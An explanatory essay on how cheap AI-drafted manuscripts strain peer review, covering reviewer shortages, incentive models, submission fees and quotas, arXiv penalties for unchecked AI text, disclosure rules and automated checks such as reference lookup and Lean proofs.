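Checking also improves the odds of acceptance only if reviewers can tell careful papers from careless ones. Mu (2024), in *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review*, models authors who choose how much effort to put into their research, knowing that a journal will sometimes accept a bad paper and reject a good one. The share of good papers that an author produces is

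1 − 1 / (θ × gap)

Here θ is the author's skill, and the gap is the difference between a good paper's chance of acceptance and a bad one's. For an author with a skill of 5, 75% of papers are good when the gap is 0.8, and 50% are good when it is 0.4. The author does worse research when reviewers become less accurate, because effort then raises the chance of acceptance by less.

### Reviewers are harder to recruit

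Editors already had trouble finding reviewers before AI-drafted submissions arrived. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites work by Fox and colleagues on six ecology and evolution journals, where the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. On a major submission platform, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. At those rates, an editor who needed three reviewers would have sent about seven invitations in 2018 and 14 in 2024.

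Researchers may still be doing about as many reviews as before, because invitations on that platform more than doubled over eight years while the acceptance rate halved. The number of reviews that editors want has grown much faster than the number they get.

Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, suggest several reasons for the shortage of reviewers besides the growth in papers. More academics are on short contracts and have less time for unpaid work. Preprints have removed one benefit of reviewing, an early look at new results. Researchers also find it easier to ignore an email than a letter from an editor they know.

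Many psychologists follow an informal rule about how many reviews they owe. In interviews for *Between Gift-Giving and Accumulation*, one researcher thought people should write at least two reviews for every article they publish, while another thought one was enough. A manuscript that gets two reviews at each of two journals uses four reviews. Four co-authors can make up for that by writing one each, but a sole author would have to write all four.

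*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) found that the number of single-author mathematics papers on arXiv rose by 54.7% from the first eight months of 2025 to the same months of 2026. If single-author submissions to journals grow in the same way, authors will have to review more papers for each one they submit so that reviewing keeps up.

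### How overload attracts more submissions

Bergstrom and Gross model a selective journal with room for a fixed number of papers. Authors have an imprecise idea of how good their own papers are, and submit one if

chance of acceptance × value of publication ≥ cost of submitting

If publication is worth five times the cost of submitting, authors submit any paper with at least a 20% chance of acceptance. At ten times the cost, the threshold falls to 10%.

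In Bergstrom and Gross's equation, only the ratio of reward to cost matters, so halving the cost of preparing a manuscript has the same effect as doubling the reward for publishing it. They don't model AI drafting, but if AI halves the cost while stronger pressure doubles the reward, the 20% threshold falls to 5%. Pressure and AI drafting therefore reinforce each other, though neither depends on the other.

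A rise in submissions can cause a further rise. Editors have to ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less suitable ones, so reviews become less accurate. Less accurate reviews give weak papers a better chance of acceptance, which leads more authors to submit them. Authors as a group gain nothing from the extra submissions, because the number of places is fixed. Suppose a field produces 100 papers, the journal accepts 20, and each publication is worth five times the effort of submitting a paper. The total reward is then worth the effort of 100 submissions. If authors submit 50 papers, their effort equals half of the reward, and if they submit 80, it equals four fifths.

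Having several similar journals adds to reviewers' work, since authors can send a rejected paper to the next one. In one example, having several journals gave reviewers more work but also improved the average quality of published papers, because journals became more selective.

Editors can protect reviewers by desk-rejecting more papers. When Bergstrom and Gross added desk rejection to the model with one journal, authors, readers and reviewers all benefited. Desk rejection works less well with several journals because they share reviewers. An editor who sends out a doubtful paper gets all the benefit of the reviews, but tiring the reviewers hurts every journal, so each editor desk-rejects fewer papers than would be best for the field.

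The claim that overload makes reviews less accurate is the weakest part of this argument. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) describes an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where two independent panels reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of submissions. At that rate, if each panel accepts a quarter of the papers, the second would reject half of those the first accepted. Random decisions would produce disagreement on 37.5%, so the panels did better than chance, but not by much.

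When the experiment was repeated in 2021 with five times as many submissions, the rate of disagreement was the same. This is evidence that volume does not strongly affect accuracy, at least when a conference can recruit many more reviewers as it grows. However, Wang and colleagues describe research on 18,787 submissions in which acceptance became a weaker predictor of later citations. The feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong it is.

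### When weak papers look ambitious

Easier drafting can harm peer review in ways other than increasing submissions. In Achim's model, the number of researchers stays fixed, and the harm arises because editors can no longer tell strong work from weak.

The editor can see how ambitious a paper is, but not how good its author is. Ambitious papers get a different kind of review from modest ones, and researchers value what a review can establish about their work. Suppose a weak researcher would gain the equivalent of 30 hours by getting the review meant for ambitious papers. If making a modest paper look ambitious takes 40 extra hours, the researcher won't bother, but if AI cuts that to 10 hours, it becomes worthwhile.

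The editor can respond by demanding even more from ambitious papers, but reviewers then have to read the extra material. Alternatively, the editor can make the two kinds of review more alike, which gives weak papers more attention than they deserve and strong papers less. Achim proves that once papers are easy enough to produce, making them easier still can't increase the amount of knowledge that reviewers verify and may reduce it, even if the editor always makes the best possible decision.

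Reviewers can make the loss larger. Achim assumes that they volunteer because they want to contribute to science, so they give less time when an hour of reviewing achieves less. In one version of the model, if 1% more reviewer time verifies 0.5% more knowledge, this withdrawal makes a small loss about a third larger.

If editors could observe quality directly, making manuscripts easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge. Achim's remedies therefore include better early information about quality, along with tools that save reviewers time. A Registered Report gives editors some of that information, because they judge the methods before there are results to polish.

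These results describe what eventually happens, and Achim doesn't estimate how far production costs must fall. The model also assumes that AI lowers the cost of writing papers but not the cost of reviewers' time. Editors can still tell papers apart to some extent, since those at *Organization Science* desk-rejected heavily AI-written submissions much more often than submissions with little AI writing. Even if reviewers verify less, society may benefit overall because research costs less to produce.

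### Charging authors or limiting them

A journal can discourage submissions with a fee. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, examined 500 economics journals and found that 113 charge a submission fee, with a median of $143. Of the 50 highest-ranked journals, 34 charge a fee, compared with only one of the 50 lowest-ranked.

Suppose that a paper is worth $10,000 to its author in a leading journal and $6,000 in the next journal down. Ignoring delays, a 5% chance at the leading journal is worth 5% of the $4,000 difference, or $200, so a $143 fee doesn't deter the author. At a 2% chance, the attempt is worth only $80, and the author goes straight to the second journal. This saves work for the first journal's reviewers, but the second journal still needs reviewers. A fee reduces the total reviewing work only if some authors give up, try fewer journals or choose ones that ask for fewer reviews.

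Fourie points out that a fee selects the papers whose authors most want to publish there, not necessarily the best papers. Someone who will lose a job without another publication values the chance to submit more than a tenured colleague with a better manuscript does. If both can afford the fee, it could therefore deter the colleague first.

Many authors can't easily afford a submission fee. Fourie cites research on accounting and finance in which these fees narrowed the choices of authors with fewer resources. Of the 500 economics journals, 88 waive the fee for authors in low-income countries and 18 have a student rate, but country-based waivers don't help poorly paid researchers in rich countries.

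Journals could also use fees to pay reviewers. If a journal charges $143 per submission, desk-rejects half and gets 2.5 reports on each of the rest, it could pay about $114 per report. Bergstrom and Gross favour experiments with payment, because employers normally use wages to attract more labour, and small payments have sped up reviews in recent trials. They also warn that people who review out of duty may feel insulted by a low payment and stop.

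A quota limits how many papers each author may submit. In *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, Lawford (2026) compares a quota with a fee that produces the same number of submissions. Suppose every author has ten drafts whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If authors submit everything, the average value is 0.5. If each can submit only two, they choose their best, and the average rises to 0.86.

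If a fee deters all authors equally, it does slightly better than the quota, at 0.90, because someone with four excellent drafts can submit all four. But authors differ in how much a fee deters them, and in this example the quota does better once the standard deviation of that sensitivity exceeds about 15% of its average. The real variation is probably much larger, since $143 means little to a professor with a grant and a lot to many doctoral students.

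As drafts multiply, the fee has to rise to hold submissions steady, and it can eventually exclude some authors completely. Suppose each author has eight drafts, the fee is set to bring in an average of two per author, and half of the authors are twice as sensitive to it as the rest. The less sensitive half then submit four papers each, and the others submit none. The submitted papers have an average value of 0.75, compared with 0.83 under a quota of two.

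The quota's advantage depends on authors knowing which of their papers are best. Lawford cites a study at one conference in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. Authors are bad at judging their chances of acceptance, though. At another conference, in computer science, about a quarter of papers got in, but the median author expected a 70% chance. The other important assumption is that authors who are less sensitive to fees don't also have better papers. If they do, a fee can work better than a quota.

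A quota should also encourage checking. An author who has used up this year's submissions can't spend the 20 hours on another paper for the same journal, and an author with two submissions left loses more by wasting one on a careless draft. A flat fee has a weaker effect, because an author who can afford it may still send another paper instead of checking the last one.

### New limits on submissions

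Lawford lists several quotas that journals and preprint servers have recently introduced:

| Where | Limit | Start |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Two new submissions a month, with no more than three active at once | October 2026 for the monthly limit |
| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | A yearly quota for each author | July 2026 |
| *The Accounting Review* | Eight first-round submissions in any 24 months | In force by 2026 |
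| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* | Three submissions a year, of which no more than two may be desk-rejected | January 2027, after a pilot |

The last rule also makes a desk rejection worse for the author, so it discourages careless drafts more directly than a simple limit on the number of submissions does. *California Management Review* already had limits on submissions but found them inadequate and added a fee in September 2026.

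arXiv's monthly limit allows 16 papers in eight months, far more than most people write. Nee and colleagues found that only 3.80% of mathematics authors on arXiv had at least five papers in the first eight months of 2026, up from 2.45% a year earlier, and 0.49% had at least ten. The limit will mostly affect people who post several papers at once, so it may do little to reduce the total, which reached 40,363 in September 2026.

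*Position* (2026), which is about machine-learning conferences, argues that quotas give marginal relief at best, because prolific authors would take their names off less important papers rather than withhold the papers. This objection is reasonable where a senior researcher has many co-authors. However, a paper no longer counts towards a researcher's total once their name is removed, so a quota could weaken the incentive to collect authorships even if the number of manuscripts hardly changes.

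STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has made the most unusual changes. According to its program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each may submit at most five papers to the 2027 conference. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work.

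The conference's public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. A limit of five papers per author doesn't stop more people from submitting one or two. There might have been even more submissions without the limit, but data from one conference in one year isn't enough to tell.

The video may help with checking more than the limit does. Explaining a paper takes little time for an author who understands it and much longer for one who has to learn it first. Achim expects easy drafting to erase this kind of difference between strong and weak authors. AI can write a script for the video, so the requirement works best if reviewers can also ask questions.

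### Penalties for unchecked AI text

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced, Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's computer science section, said in a statement quoted by Research Information. The server was enforcing an existing policy more strictly, according to CERN Courier (2026). Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told the magazine that the standard is "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment.

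The ban can affect an author for longer than a year. Authors can ask for reinstatement after that year, but in some cases they must first submit work, typically three papers, that has passed peer review elsewhere. Co-authors who agreed to be named on the paper share the responsibility. When a collaboration has thousands of members, arXiv leaves the main penalty to the collaboration.

In the example at the start of this section, checking was worthwhile under a 500-hour penalty if it cut the risk of getting caught by at least 2.8 percentage points. A physicist could easily lose that much time to a year's ban from arXiv, because physicists post nearly everything there, while a psychologist who rarely uses it would lose little.

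The chance of getting caught is harder to raise than the penalty. arXiv uses a detection program and relies on complaints from readers. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The audit of 111 million references measured arXiv's rate of invented references only up to August 2025, so repeating it on papers from late 2026 would be a good test of the ban.

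In January 2026 arXiv also made it harder for newcomers to post. They used to need only an email address from a reputable institution. They now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, a change meant to reduce fraudulent submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026). This may exclude some honest researchers who lack contacts, and it doesn't stop careless authors who already have access.

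### Disclosure rules and hiring rules

Journals have asked authors to disclose AI use more often than they have restricted it. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (He and Bu, 2026) covers 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and most of those required disclosure. AI writing grew about as quickly at journals with a policy as at those without one. In a separate set of 75,000 papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed using AI.

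The tiny number of disclosures is a sign that the disclosure rules failed, although some of the journals may not have required disclosure. The growth in AI writing isn't necessarily such a sign, because the rules don't forbid it. Authors may fear that admitting to AI use will make editors think less of a paper, and they face little risk if they stay silent. Disclosure would also give editors little evidence of how carefully a paper was checked, because authors could honestly state that AI helped with the text whether they had read every reference or none.

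Some publishers no longer require authors to disclose AI-assisted writing. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* reports that the Association for Computing Machinery has dropped this requirement, and argues that the real problem is papers nobody is accountable for.

Other researchers want to change the reward for publishing. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a proposal by a group of faculty in theoretical computer science. Hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. A fourth new paper would help only if it was better than one of the other three, so a candidate would often gain more by checking or improving those.

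Judging applicants on three works would reduce the value of each paper, which Bergstrom and Gross also suggest, though they are unsure whether science would benefit overall. They note that no single journal can reduce this value, because the whole scientific community sets it. A single department can change its own hiring, but its applicants will keep writing for the other departments they apply to. Committees may also prefer the most surprising works. Higginson and Munafò used a model to predict that this preference would encourage small, unreliable studies.

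### What automated checks can verify

Software can make checking less work for both authors and journals. The simplest kind looks up every reference in a database. If 1% of real references fail to match because they are obscure or badly formatted, 39% of honest papers with 50 references will have at least one flagged. A journal therefore can't reject every flagged paper, but an editor can ask the author for a copy of the missing source.

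The software confirms that a cited work exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it or that any author has read it. Careless authors can run the software before they submit and replace each fake reference with a real paper on roughly the right subject. The reference list would then look clean even though nobody had checked the rest of the manuscript, and editors would lose one of the clearest signs of an unchecked draft. Sigurðsson expects any such tool to be useful only briefly, because AI tools improve and authors adapt to the checks.

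Fourie's study of journal fees shows how an author can use AI carefully. Fourie used AI tools to collect the data, derive results and draft the paper, disclosed this on the first page, and claims to have reviewed every statement. In five of 146 cases, two automated collections differed on whether a journal charged a fee. Fourie then checked 29 journals by hand, including the nine most doubtful, and corrected two classifications and three amounts. Comparing two automated runs finds only the errors they don't share, so checking some cases by hand is still necessary.

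AI can also review the argument itself. STOC 2026 offered authors an optional AI review of their mathematics before the deadline. The program committee didn't see the results, so authors could fix gaps without embarrassment. *Fighting Fire with Fire* proposes that journals use a language model as a first reviewer, with editors supervising it and authors able to contest its reviews. This could free expert reviewers for harder judgments, but authors could also revise a draft until a similar model gave it a favorable review, even if the research hadn't improved.

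Mathematics has the strongest form of automated checking. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks every step. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement is true. Someone still has to confirm that this statement means what the paper claims. For example, if a definition accidentally contains conditions that no object can meet, the program will correctly accept almost any theorem about such objects, because none exist to contradict it.

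For *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a subject and access to papers and software, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs that Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate would take months to review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked. They argue that peer review assumes authors have already checked their own work, and that later review cannot replace that check.

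The proof assistant Lean can't verify most of what matters in a psychology paper, such as whether 200 people really took part or why the researchers excluded 15 of them. To check these things, a journal needs the raw data and the code, but independent teams that tried to reproduce recent articles in *Psychological Science* found that even these are often not enough.
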